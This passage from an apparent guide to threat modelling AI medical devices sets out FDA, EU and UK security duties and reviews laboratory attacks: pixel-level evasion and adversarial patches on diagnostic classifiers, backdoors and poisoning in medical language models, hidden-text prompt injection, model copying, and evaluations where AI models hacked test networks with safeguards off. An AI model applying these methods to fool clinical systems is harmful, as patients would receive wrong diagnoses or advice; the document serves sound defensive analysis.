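- The updatability and patchability view follows an update from the manufacturer's server to the device, including any equipment on the way that the manufacturer doesn't control.
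- Security use case views cover the functions through which an attack could affect safety or effectiveness, such as reporting a diagnostic result.

The multi-patient view is particularly useful for AI because a substituted weights file could change the estimates for every patient at every hospital that installs it, whereas an altered video affects one patient. Without this view, a team that lists both attacks under "tampering" might give them the same priority. If the threat model already contains a view, the manufacturer does not have to repeat it elsewhere.

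The amount of documentation should increase with the security risk. An unconnected thermometer needs little, but the same thermometer needs much more if it is connected to a network or helps to control a treatment. The FDA treats security risk separately from the risk of ordinary software faults, since a device can have a serious software risk and a small security risk, or the reverse.

### Exploitability in place of probability

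The FDA prefers exploitability because, in its view, neither past data nor modelling can give the likelihood of a security incident.

Before launch, a manufacturer can either assume the worst case and take measures to match, or justify a more moderate rating with reasons that will hold for the whole life of the device. The FDA expects attacks to get easier over time. If a penetration tester, someone hired to break in, can exploit a weakness before launch, real attackers will probably become more able to do so later. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are already using, and the FDA wants manufacturers to design these out.

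The agency warns that a bug acceptable in an ordinary software assessment may be unacceptable in a security assessment, because attackers look for rare failures.

Suppose CathEF badly misreads one angiogram in 10,000 because of a rare mark at the edge of the frame. At about a hundred jobs a week, a safety engineer would expect one such error about every two years. An attacker who discovers the cause can add the mark to any video, so the old error rate is no longer a good guide to how often the error will happen. A security assessor would ask who can add the mark and how hard it is to discover.

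The FDA adapted its definition of exploitability from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which people use to rate software flaws. The definition fits a missing password check better than evasion, where the weakness lies in what the model learned and an ordinary patch may not remove it. A developer can still rate evasion by the access, knowledge and number of queries the attack requires, but should explain the scale. The FDA already asks developers for their scoring method, their criteria for accepting a risk, and their method for carrying security risks over into the safety assessment.

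### Passing a risk to the hospital

The FDA accepts that manufacturers may transfer some risks to users under certain conditions. The manufacturer should first know and assess all the relevant information about the risks, including those inherited from suppliers, and communicate it to users. It should also explain what will happen when support for the device ends, and consider whether users are able to manage the risks.

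The last condition is the most demanding. The FDA suggests including tasks transferred to users in usability testing, where people try to use the device as intended. If the developer of CathEF relies on hospitals to switch on DICOM authentication, it could give its instructions to several hospital engineers and watch whether they can follow them. If they can't, the instructions are not an adequate measure against the risk.

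The instructions need enough detail for the hospital to act on. The FDA's examples include the network ports the device uses, recommended firewalls and password rules, the SBOM, and how to respond to an incident. Poor security information can have legal consequences, because a device without adequate directions for use may count as misbranded.

Hospitals and doctors have an interest in keeping these transfers few. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. That argument is persuasive for a model's training data, which a hospital usually can't inspect, but less so for the hospital's own firewall, which the manufacturer can't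 configure. The FDA describes medical device security as a responsibility that manufacturers share with hospitals, clinicians and patients.

### Tracing a threat to its test

The FDA asks for traceability, meaning that a reader can follow links between the threat model, the risk assessment, the software bill of materials (SBOM) and the tests. This is meant to prevent a submission from containing a good threat model and a good test report that are unrelated.

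One threat to CathEF is that someone substitutes its weights file during an update. The threat model would identify the route from the update server to the hospital. The risk assessment would rate the threat before and after the chosen measure, such as checking a digital signature whenever the model loads. The SBOM would list the library that performs the check, so that the team finds out if someone discovers a flaw in it. The test for this measure would change one byte of the file and confirm that the system does not load it. If a later update replaces the library, the team can use the links between these documents to find which test to repeat and which risk rating to reconsider.

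Traceability also helps reviewers find measures that were documented but never implemented. If the signature check has no test linked to it, a reviewer can ask for one. But the links only cover what the team has written down, so they won't reveal a threat that nobody thought of.

The FDA describes the software bill of materials (SBOM) in terms of software components and the other software they depend on, so a developer has to decide whether to list model weights and training datasets as well. Listing them seems sensible, because a team that learns a public dataset was poisoned will want to know which of its models used it.

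The FDA wants evidence that each measure works against the threats in the threat model. It also expects vulnerability testing and penetration testing, with reports that give the penetration test's scope, duration and methods and the testers' degree of independence. If an outside company did the testing, the manufacturer should submit the original report. A summary could leave out an unfavorable finding or the fact that the testers never had access to the model.

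### The seven AI risks in the draft

The FDA's draft guidance on AI devices names seven risks that attackers can cause or worsen. These are examples, so a developer can add others.

| Risk | Attack or effect | What the attacker does, in the FDA's account |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Attack | Injects false or maliciously altered data |
| Model inversion or stealing | Attack | Uses forged or altered data to infer details from a model or copy it |
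| Model evasion | Attack | Crafts or changes inputs so that the model misclassifies them |
| Data leakage | Effect | Exploits a weakness to reach training data or patients' inputs |
| Overfitting | Effect | Makes the model fit its training data too closely, so that it copes badly with modified patient data |
| Model bias | Effect | Manipulates training data, plants a backdoor, or exploits a bias the model already has |
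| Performance drift | Effect | Gradually shifts the input data, or exploits a changing environment |

The middle column does not come from the FDA. Poisoning, inversion, stealing and evasion are attacks, while overfitting, bias and drift are conditions of a model that commonly arise without an attacker. Data leakage is also a result rather than a specific attack, since data can leak through a stolen password, an open server or the model's own answers.

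A threat model with one row for each of the seven would therefore list some attacks twice and leave others vague. For example, someone who poisons CathEF's training data so that the model overestimates the ejection fraction in women has caused bias by poisoning. A reader can't tell from a row labelled only "bias" who could do this or where to put a measure. It is clearer to list the attack and record the bias as its effect. The team can then check the effects on the FDA's list to see whether it has missed a way to cause any of them.

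The FDA also mentions drift in the same draft when it discusses monitoring a device's performance after launch. The causes it lists there include changes in the patient population and corrupted data, so the monitoring plan should name who checks whether someone caused a fall in accuracy deliberately.

The FDA's draft also describes model inversion and stealing too narrowly, as attacks that use forged or altered data. An attacker can extract a model using genuine angiograms, so a developer who adopted the draft's wording might overlook a licensed user who copies the model.

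The seven do not include prompt injection, so the developer of a device built on MedGemma, the report-writing model in PACS-AI, would have to add it.

At a minimum, the FDA asks for penetration testing and fuzz testing, which feeds a system malformed inputs. Fuzz testing might send CathEF a video with a damaged header or an impossible number of frames. It is unlikely to find an adversarial example, because an adversarial example is a well-formed file. A penetration tester might try evasion, but could also test only the network. A developer could therefore run both tests and learn nothing about evasion or poisoning. The draft partly covers this gap with a request that the manufacturer explain how its testing suits the model's risks. That explanation probably deserves more of a reviewer's attention than the names of the tests.

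The FDA also recommends defending against poisoning by validating, authenticating and cleaning the data, looking for anomalies, and comparing cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints that change when a file changes. For evasion, it suggests strictly checking that inputs look as expected. For both attacks, it suggests adversarial training, which means training the model on attacked examples.

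Measures against attackers who use forged data to cause overfitting or bias include data authentication, continuous performance monitoring, and watermarks hidden in the model. Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about a single patient's record. Secure multi-party computation lets several hospitals train a model together without showing one another their data. For data leakage, the manufacturer should describe its access controls, any encryption, and how it removes identifying details.

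Laboratory tests can show how well these measures work, but some are odd choices even before testing. A watermark can help prove that a rival copied the model, but it doesn't make the model less biased. Secure multi-party computation hides each hospital's data from the others, which could make a poisoned contribution harder to spot. A hash can show that a file hasn't changed since the hash was computed, so it won't reveal doctored scans that a technician added beforehand.

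The FDA asks manufacturers who use adversarial training to explain how they manage any loss of accuracy, and it asks a similar question about differential privacy. A coverage record that lists "adversarial training" without the model's accuracy before and after would leave the question about accuracy unanswered.

The draft refers readers to the FDA's 2023 cybersecurity guidance for general recommendations. The FDA has since replaced that guidance, so a developer using the draft should look up those recommendations in the February 2026 version.

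### Generative AI and the discussion paper

The discussion paper of August 2026 deals mainly with whether generative AI devices give safe and competent answers. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, sorts the discussion paper's 26 questions into risk assessment, evaluation before launch, monitoring after launch, confidential files on the underlying models, and agentic systems, with no category for security.

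According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, the FDA lists ten elements a benchmark might cover. One is whether a device stays within its intended scope under adversarial prompting, prompt injection, emotional manipulation and long conversations that drift off topic. A device that refuses too many legitimate requests also fails.

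Such a benchmark would be useful evidence, but it could not replace a threat model. It can measure how often a report-writing model obeys a set of hidden instructions without showing who is able to put them into a patient's file. An attacker who knows the test can also write different instructions.

The paper also proposes placing each function of a device on a grid. One axis runs from giving general information to acting without supervision, and the other measures the consequences of relying on a wrong answer. Lenz compares the grid to ISO 14971, the safety standard that combines probability and severity, because errors are more likely to cause harm when there is less human oversight.

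This grid does not measure exploitability. Two tools might draft the same kind of report for the same doctors, but one reads only images from the hospital's own scanner, while the other also reads letters from outside clinics. Both would have the same position on the grid, though the second gives an attacker a much easier way to inject a prompt. A developer should therefore not use the grid to decide which attacks are in scope.

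Many generative devices depend on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company trained and may update. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's alert, reports that the device manufacturer would still have to evaluate the finished device. The FDA asks how manufacturers could detect and respond to a supplier's updates, for example through contracts and technical controls. It also suggests voluntary master files, in which the supplier would give the agency confidential information for manufacturers to cite. Innolitics lists possible contents, including the origin of the training data, guardrails and promises to announce updates. Such a file could help with supply chain threats that a manufacturer can't investigate itself. But the FDA acknowledges that suppliers have little incentive to disclose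 this information.

Innolitics strongly favours the FDA accepting more uncertainty before launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards. It argues that a study before launch tests one version on one population, whereas monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. This argument works better for drift than for attacks, because altering a single patient's scan will hardly change the average accuracy that a monitoring system tracks.

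The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The best-known disputes in the comments concern responsibility and the burden of regulation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks for objective criteria and worked examples for placing a device on the grid. It warns that sharp boundaries would encourage manufacturers to design around the categories instead of the actual risk. A developer could do the same with a threat model, for instance by describing a tool as "informational" when doctors will act on its output.

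Covington thinks formal policy on generative AI could be months or years away. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, but key guidance followed only years later, and policy emerged from individual decisions in the meantime. Developers of generative devices will probably have to rely on the general cybersecurity guidance and whatever they learn in meetings with reviewers.

### The AAMI standards

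Two documents from AAMI, an American association that writes standards for medical technology, help with the details. TIR57 describes a process for managing security risk and connects it to the safety process. ANSI/AAMI SW96 turns this into specific requirements for a device's whole life, within the framework of ISO 14971. The FDA recommends a security risk management plan and report like those described in the two documents. It considers such a report sufficient evidence for the risk management process, but the manufacturer still has to show that its measures work.

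According to *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, a law firm's article, AAMI CR515:2025 supplements SW96 with machine learning advice on threat modelling, tying risk to patient safety, and measures for each stage of a model's life. The article's list of threats includes membership inference, manipulated predictions and compromised machine learning libraries, which don't have their own entries among the FDA's seven. A team could reasonably use SW96 for the process and CR515 to check its list of attacks.

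### Europe and the United Kingdom

In the European Union, a clinical model can fall under two laws. One is the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021. Its Annex I requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, with information security as part of risk management. They must also protect devices, as far as possible, against unauthorised access that could stop them from working as intended. Manufacturers must set out the minimum hardware, network characteristics and IT security measures that the software needs, which gives a hospital a written statement of what the manufacturer is relying on it to do.

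The Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together the member states' authorities, explains these duties in non-binding guidance, MDCG 2019-16. The group asks manufacturers to consider the environment in which the device will be used and the misuse they can reasonably foresee, and it treats security as a responsibility they share with hospitals and others.

Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the developer must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components), adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. All of these except model flaws are attacks, so the list fits a threat model better than the FDA's seven risks.

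The phrase "unauthorised third parties" clearly covers a criminal on the network, but it may not cover a technician who has permission to handle training data and uses that access to add doctored scans. The Article's mention of data poisoning is not limited to unauthorised third parties, so a developer would be unwise to exclude insiders because of that phrase.

Under the EU AI Act, AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if the device needs an assessment by an outside body, as most diagnostic software does under the Medical Device Regulation. MDCG 2025-6, which explains how the two laws fit together, allows manufacturers to keep one set of technical documentation for both. A single threat model can therefore serve both laws if it covers the attacks in Article 15(5) of the AI Act.

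Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, these duties begin for medical devices on August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that date to as late as August 2, 2028. The following month it proposed changes to the medical device rules that would also reduce how much of the AI Act applies directly to devices. Manufacturers should check the current text of both laws before planning around either date.

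Great Britain still regulates devices under its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU directives and don't list attacks on machine learning. In 2021, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency announced a reform programme for software and AI that included cybersecurity. Northern Ireland follows the EU's Medical Device Regulation. A manufacturer that prepares a threat model for the FDA or the EU will have most of the security information a British reviewer is likely to ask for.

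### What manufacturers have to explain about excluded threats

None of these regimes clearly asks for a list of excluded attacks with a reason for each. They do ask for explanations of other omissions, which a reviewer can use to work out which attacks are out of scope.

| Regime | What the manufacturer explains |
|---|---|
| Section 524B | Nothing about individual excluded threats |
| FDA final guidance | Its assumptions and system boundary, any missing architecture view, and any test finding it has not fixed |
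| FDA draft on AI devices | How its testing suits the risks of the model |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Why any general safety and performance requirement does not apply |
| EU AI Act | Its cybersecurity measures, with "where appropriate" leaving room for judgement |
| Great Britain's 2002 regulations | Nothing specific to attacks on AI |

The final guidance comes closest. Besides the explanations in the table, the FDA recommends that manufacturers describe functions that are built into the device but switched off, and give assurance that nobody can activate or misuse them. Suppose a company sells CathEF on a platform that also contains MedGemma, which it leaves disabled. To exclude prompt injection, the company should show that neither a hospital administrator nor an intruder with that administrator's password can turn MedGemma on, because saying that it doesn't use the language model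 would be a poor reason on its own.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires an explanation for each general requirement that doesn't apply, rather than for each attack left out. Protection against unauthorised access is one of these requirements, and it applies to practically any networked model. A manufacturer can therefore accept the requirement, describe its passwords and encryption, and never mention evasion. Article 15(5) of the AI Act makes evasion harder to leave out because it names adversarial examples, but a manufacturer could still decide that measures against them are not "appropriate" without explaining why.

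A developer who wants one document for all these reviewers could use the attacks in Article 15(5) and the FDA's seven risks as a checklist, with an entry for each item, including those ruled out of scope. For CathEF, the entry on prompt injection would need only a sentence about the model's inputs. The entry on white-box evasion would be longer because that attack depends on who could obtain the weights.

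## Laboratory attacks: which threats have been shown to work

Experiments can settle whether white-box evasion works against medical models, which partly determines whether it deserves a long entry in a threat model. Researchers give a simulated attacker some access, such as the model's weights or the ability to edit an image, and measure how much worse the model performs. They can't measure whether a real attacker has the same access, so the developer has to work that out from the product's design and how hospitals use it.

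### Evasion in medical images

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) built three classifiers, similar to ones then in the news, to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and melanoma in close-up photographs of moles. For each classifier, they retrained ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on public medical images.

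Their main attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), uses the model's calculations to decide whether to lighten or darken each pixel. It works in small steps and never changes a pixel by more than e, which the group set to 0.02, or about five grey levels. They also tried a visible patch that an attacker could paste onto any image. The table gives each classifier's accuracy.

| Images given to the classifier | Retina | Chest X-ray | Moles |
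|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Small changes, attacker knows the weights | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Small changes made for a different model | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Patch, attacker knows the weights | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Patch made for a different model | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch cut from a real medical image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

With small changes to the images, the white-box attacker made the classifiers give a wrong answer on every test image, and their average confidence in those answers was 100%. A hospital that sent only low-confidence cases to a doctor would have caught practically none of these errors.

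The black-box attacker didn't have the target's weights, so Finlayson and colleagues trained a second model with the same architecture, altered images to fool it, and tried those images on the target. A real outsider would have to know or guess the architecture. They thought this would be fairly easy, because nearly all the most successful medical image models of the time were retrained versions of a few public networks, and researchers tend to publish such details.

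The last row of the table is a control, a patch cut from a real image. It did far less damage than the designed patches, so they did more than cover part of the picture. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that an eye doctor could stick a designed patch on the camera's lens. The image would then contain the attack from the moment of capture, and a digital signature added afterwards would still be valid.

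Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, imagine an insurer that pays for the removal of a mole only if a classifier labels it malignant. Fraudsters would probably start by sending in pictures of other patients' moles. If the insurer started checking whose mole it was, they might switch to making invisible changes to pictures of the patient's own mole. Such checks are feasible because many medical images are nearly as individual as fingerprints. An identity check on angiograms could likewise push someone trying to fool CathEF from swapping images to altering them invisibly.

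A fraudster could also alter only borderline cases. Specialists often disagree about these, so an expert reviewing the image might not be able to say that the classifier's answer was wrong.

*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* updates this work with an image generator. Pal and colleagues set no limit on the change to each pixel and relied on the generator to keep the X-rays realistic. The atelectasis classifiers' AUROC scores fell from between 0.68 and 0.79 to between 0.39 and 0.56. When the networks classified many diseases at once, their scores fell from between 0.78 and 0.83 to between 0.44 and 0.49.

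Those last figures are close to what guessing would produce, whereas the white-box attacks in the 2018 experiment drove the AUROC to zero, meaning the model ranked every healthy case above every diseased one. In the many-disease test, Pal and colleagues' attack was untargeted and caused several kinds of error. The network classified one X-ray with fluid around the lung as emphysema, and it classified three X-rays labelled as having no disease as diseased. Such errors would be enough for a saboteur, but a fraudster who needs one particular diagnosis would want more control over the result.

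Pal and colleagues also ran PGD for comparison. In the atelectasis test, it lowered their ResNet's AUROC only from 0.76 to 0.75. The tasks and settings differ from those of 2018, but the gap between the results is so large that the newer PGD attack was probably weaker than it could have been. Their claim that redrawing an X-ray works better than changing its pixels is therefore less well supported than their finding that redrawing works.

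A claim of robustness up to some value of e doesn't cover redrawn images. Pal and colleagues leave open whether those images would fool a model the attacker had never seen. They also call their clinical readings an initial assessment and want several radiologists to repeat them.

Gabriel and Yusuf (2026) wrote *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* with a view to primary health centres in Nigeria, where specialists are scarce and community health workers use decision-support software. They retrained a network called DenseNet121 on 600 chest X-rays to distinguish COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal lungs, then tested it on 150 more. An attack using the smallest image change they tried (ε = 0.021) reduced accuracy from 89.3% to 62.0%. The model had recognised all 50 COVID-19 cases before the attack, but under attack it recognised 36 and classified another 13 as other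 pneumonia.

With so few images, the true accuracy under attack could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 70%. Doubling e even produced a slightly higher figure, 64.0%. Gabriel and Yusuf's attack took one step, while the attack on the 2018 models took twenty, so the result doesn't show that this model is tougher than those, which scored zero at almost the same e.

They go on to suggest that scanner calibration and image compression cause changes of a similar size, so clinical models may already be failing like this in ordinary use. That doesn't follow, because random changes tend to cancel out, as in the example of the 10,000-pixel X-ray. Finlayson and colleagues likewise stress in their 2019 article that adversarial noise has almost no chance of arising by accident. Compression may well hurt a model, but a developer has to test that separately.

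Gabriel and Yusuf also tested two language models on 20 written cases in standard English and in Nigerian Pidgin. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 80% correct in English to 65% in Pidgin, a difference of three cases. N-ATLAS, which its developers built for Nigerian languages, fell from 85% to 55%, a difference of six cases. A patient who speaks Pidgin isn't attacking the model, so this problem belongs with accidents, though it may well be more urgent than evasion for a clinic in Oyo State.

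These experiments are good evidence that someone who can edit an image and has the model's weights, or a close substitute, can often cause a wrong answer. A developer should assume the same of a new image model until tests show otherwise. Chest X-ray experiments provide no evidence about whether an insurance fraudster could get CathEF's weights.

### Evasion through a questionnaire

Evasion also works on data other than images. In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems*, Liu (2025) attacked a program that chooses which health questions to ask a person and then predicts whether they will die within four years. The program was 89% accurate on US survey data. Liu assumed a white-box attacker and tried six attack methods on data from 1,000 people whom the program had classified correctly.

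A doctor might notice absurd answers, so Liu wrote 247 rules to keep the altered answers plausible. One rule allows pregnancy only in women aged 15 to 50. Another requires a patient with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition, to have smoked or breathed in something harmful at work. This is a sensible way to limit an attacker because the rules come from the clinical setting rather than a convenient formula.

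Liu reports success rates of 33% to 65%, depending on the method, but each is an average over seven values of e, the limit on how far an answer can be changed. The answers run on a scale from −1 to 1, so the largest e, 2.0, lets an answer move from one end to the other. Liu accepts that a doctor would easily spot a change that turned a 20-year-old into a 60-year-old. At the smallest e, a twentieth of the scale, the methods succeeded between 18% and 37% of the time, which is a better guide to how well a subtle attack would work.

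Liu also claims a 97.6% success rate in producing plausible answers, meaning that 41 of 42 combinations of method and e passed a first check of physiological limits. This rate does not measure how many altered questionnaires would convince a doctor. Before an automatic repair step, only 35 of the 42 combinations kept the expected relationships between answers.

Liu concludes that questionnaires are more vulnerable than images, and reports that Finlayson and colleagues' attacks succeeded only 15% to 25% of the time. But their white-box attack succeeded every time, so the comparison, if it shows anything, suggests that images are more vulnerable. Anyone who based a threat model on Liu's ranking would put effort in the wrong place.

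A patient who wants a different result can lie on the form without knowing anything about the model. For that reason alone, a developer should include false answers in the threat model. Liu's experiment showed that an attacker with the model's weights could also quickly find which small lies would affect the result most. Even the slowest method took only about 47 seconds per person.

### Poisoning and corrupted language models

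According to the review by Abtahi and colleagues, researchers have planted backdoors in language models during instruction tuning, in which a model learns from examples of requests and good answers, and during the stage where people rate a model's answers and the ratings shape its behaviour. Researchers have also planted them through low-rank adaptation, a form of retraining that takes little compute and adds a small set of new weights to an existing model. The attacks worked on models with up to 13 billion parameters.

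Each route involves different people. Suppose a hospital uses low-rank adaptation to teach MedGemma the style of its radiology reports. The supplier may have checked the model's original training data, but those checks don't cover the hospital's reports or the person who selects them. In federated learning, several hospitals train one model without pooling their data, and any of them could submit a poisoned contribution.

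*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* describes models corrupted either through their prompts or through fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. The corrupted models recommended ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers. They could also justify bad advice convincingly enough that someone without medical training would struggle to see the problem. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) had already warned, in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, that an attacker could aim to make a model state particular falsehoods.

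Most of the uncorrupted models in the prompt and fine-tuning study also advised some patients against vaccines, for example because of a severe chronic illness or a weakened immune system. A single answer like this is therefore poor evidence of sabotage. An investigator would need to give the suspect model and an uncorrupted copy the same cases and compare how often each advised against vaccination.

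A developer can reasonably include poisoning by anyone who contributes training data, rates answers or supplies adapted weights in the threat model. The experiments are much less useful for setting a safe number of poisoned samples, because their models and training data differ from those of CathEF, which estimates a percentage from video. To learn how many doctored angiograms CathEF could tolerate, its developer would have to poison a copy of the training set and retrain the model on it.

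### Prompt injection

Prompt injection needs the least access of any attack in these experiments. Clusmann and colleagues successfully attacked GPT-4o with hidden text, without using its weights or a copy of the model, so an outside clinic that sends scans to a hospital already has the access this attack needs.

Zhang and colleagues' attack on surgical video also needs access to the video feed. If the prompt attack in the medical language model study requires changing the instructions that the software itself sends, a hospital administrator or an intruder might be able to carry it out, but an outside clinic could not. A threat model that puts all three attacks under "prompt injection" should at least list the attackers separately, since checking incoming scans would not stop an administrator from changing the software's instructions.

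The case for including this attack is strong for any language model that reads outside material, because hospitals routinely give outsiders the necessary access. A developer should retest whenever the supplier changes the model.

### Copying a model and recovering patients' data

Liu describes an experiment in which Papernot and colleagues used extraction to prepare for evasion. They targeted online classifiers that returned only labels, trained an imitation on those labels, and altered inputs to fool the imitation. More than 84% of these inputs also fooled the original. The experiment did not test a hospital product, so the figure may not carry over to one. But the experiment shows that hiding the weights and probabilities may not be enough if an attacker can send plenty of queries.

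Privacy attacks need separate evidence, because a model that is easy to fool won't necessarily reveal who was in its training data. One warning sign of such a leak is much higher accuracy on training cases than on new ones. Gabriel and Yusuf did not study privacy, but their X-ray model's accuracy was 100% on its training images and 89.3% on the test images, which is enough for a rough calculation of the risk.

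Suppose an attacker has some patients' X-rays and their true diagnoses, and guesses that a patient was in the training set whenever the model gets the diagnosis right. The guess would be correct for all of the patients who were in the set. It would also be correct for the 10.7% of other patients whom the model misdiagnoses. If half of the patients were in the training set, the attacker's accuracy would be:

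(100% + 10.7%) / 2 ≈ 55%

That is only slightly better than tossing a coin. An attacker who sees the model's probabilities might do better, since models are often more confident about cases they have trained on. The developer of a clinical model can run the same check before launch, using only the training records and similar records the model has never seen. The check can reveal a leak, but a low average doesn't rule out a leak about one unusual patient.

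### How much skill an attacker needs

A shortage of people with the necessary skills was never a very good reason to leave evasion out of a threat model, though developers sometimes exclude attacks on that basis. Liu is an independent researcher who used free software libraries, and Gabriel and Yusuf trained their model on Apple hardware. For an outsider, the harder part is probably getting into the hospital's network to reach the images or the weights.

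That part may also be getting cheaper. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, describes a test on the hardest simulated company network the institute has built. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, compromised the network without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and that the quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

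The conditions favoured the attacker because the institute switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended.

Safeguards would make the models harder to misuse. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that attackers are combining hacking software with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers. Those open models are probably less capable than Astra, so the $168 figure doesn't apply to them directly.

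The lack of defenders matters more for some hospitals than for others. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that, after a test of another model in April, the institute pointed out that its test networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A large hospital with a security team on duty might notice an intruder that behaves so carelessly, but a small clinic might not have anyone watching.

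Because of the extra starting access, the December result is relevant mainly to what happens after somebody has stolen a password or connected a laptop. The FDA's example assumption, that the attacker already controls the network, covers that situation. The result is not evidence that a model could get into a well-run hospital from the public internet.

A second evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, also found a large improvement. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges based on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. OpenAI labels a model "Critical" if it can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Its preliminary tests could not rule out that Astra meets this standard.

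It is less clear how far real attackers have caught up. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. By late November the NCSC was reporting a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, though it said they exploited familiar weaknesses. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

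The safest conclusion is that a threat model can no longer exclude an attack on the grounds that only an expert could carry it out. If the CathEF team had written that only a specialist could get from a hospital workstation to the picture archive, it should replace that claim with a control the system enforces, such as a separate login for the archive. Exclusions that don't depend on the attacker's skill, such as leaving out prompt injection for CathEF, are unaffected.

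Exclusions that depend on access should be rechecked. If every hospital that uses the product has a copy of the weights on a server, an intruder on one of those servers has them too, so a developer can't exclude white-box evasion on the grounds that nobody outside the company has the weights. The intruder might also be able to replace the file.

Even when intrusion is quick, some attacks remain more attractive than others. The attack tree for CathEF assumed six days to get onto the network and into the archive, and another twenty to prepare a convincing change to the video. If an AI model could do the first part as fast as the quickest Zero Energy run, editing the finished report would take under six hours, while altering the video would still take more than twenty days. An AI model might shorten those twenty days as well, but the institute's test didn't measure that. On these made-up numbers,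 a hospital should worry even more about edits to the report than it did before.

A finished threat model can still miss attack routes. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a network that had been through threat modelling and a security design review. It had no route planted for the models to find, but they found one.

### Deciding what a laboratory attack justifies

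Most of these experiments attacked one or a few models, often ones that the researchers had trained themselves. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (2021) tested altered images on a single diagnostic model and is unusually explicit that its findings apply only to that model. A developer who cites such a result in a threat model should treat it as a reason to test the product, and should not record the reported percentage as the product's risk.

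Researchers still need to find out how altered images affect radiologists' own diagnoses, according to the same study. Most of the figures above count a model's mistakes, but harm to the patient depends on what the doctor does next. A cardiologist who sees a strongly beating heart will probably ignore an estimated ejection fraction of 15%. An error of a few points that moves the estimate across a treatment threshold would be much harder to catch.

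Finlayson and colleagues (2019) raise a broader objection to acting on laboratory evidence. When they wrote, nobody had found a sophisticated attack of this kind in health care. They warn that acting too soon could tie medicine to inaccurate threat models and clumsy rules. Early internet engineers had often done well by leaving problems until they became real. Waiting also has a drawback, because hospital software is notoriously slow to update.

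The objection is a better argument against burdensome measures than against including a threat in the analysis. A paragraph is enough to record that evasion works in the laboratory, who would need what access, and what would make the team reconsider. Retraining a model to resist evasion may reduce its accuracy for every patient, so it needs a better reason than a successful attack on somebody else's classifier. Finlayson and colleagues suggest a measure less burdensome than retraining, which is to store a hash of each image at the moment of capture. This would expose later tampering without affecting the diagnosis, provided that the hospital can store the hashes securely.

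A lack of published attacks is a weak reason to leave a threat out. Finlayson and colleagues chose their three tasks partly because public data existed for them, and chest X-rays recur in later work. A team whose system takes an unusual input, such as coronary angiograms, may find few experiments to cite only because few outsiders have the data.

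## Laboratory tests of the defences

A developer who retrains a model to resist evasion, accepting some loss of accuracy, will want to mark evasion as "covered" in the coverage record, the table that lists each threat and the measures against it. A reviewer should accept that label only if the measure addresses that particular threat and someone has seriously tried to defeat the measure.

### Testing with an attacker who knows the defence

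In a fixed test, researchers run a set list of known attacks against a defence. In an adaptive test, the attackers know how the defence works and adjust their methods to it. Adaptive tests are closer to real conditions because hospital engineers, suppliers and former employees learn how a product's defences work.

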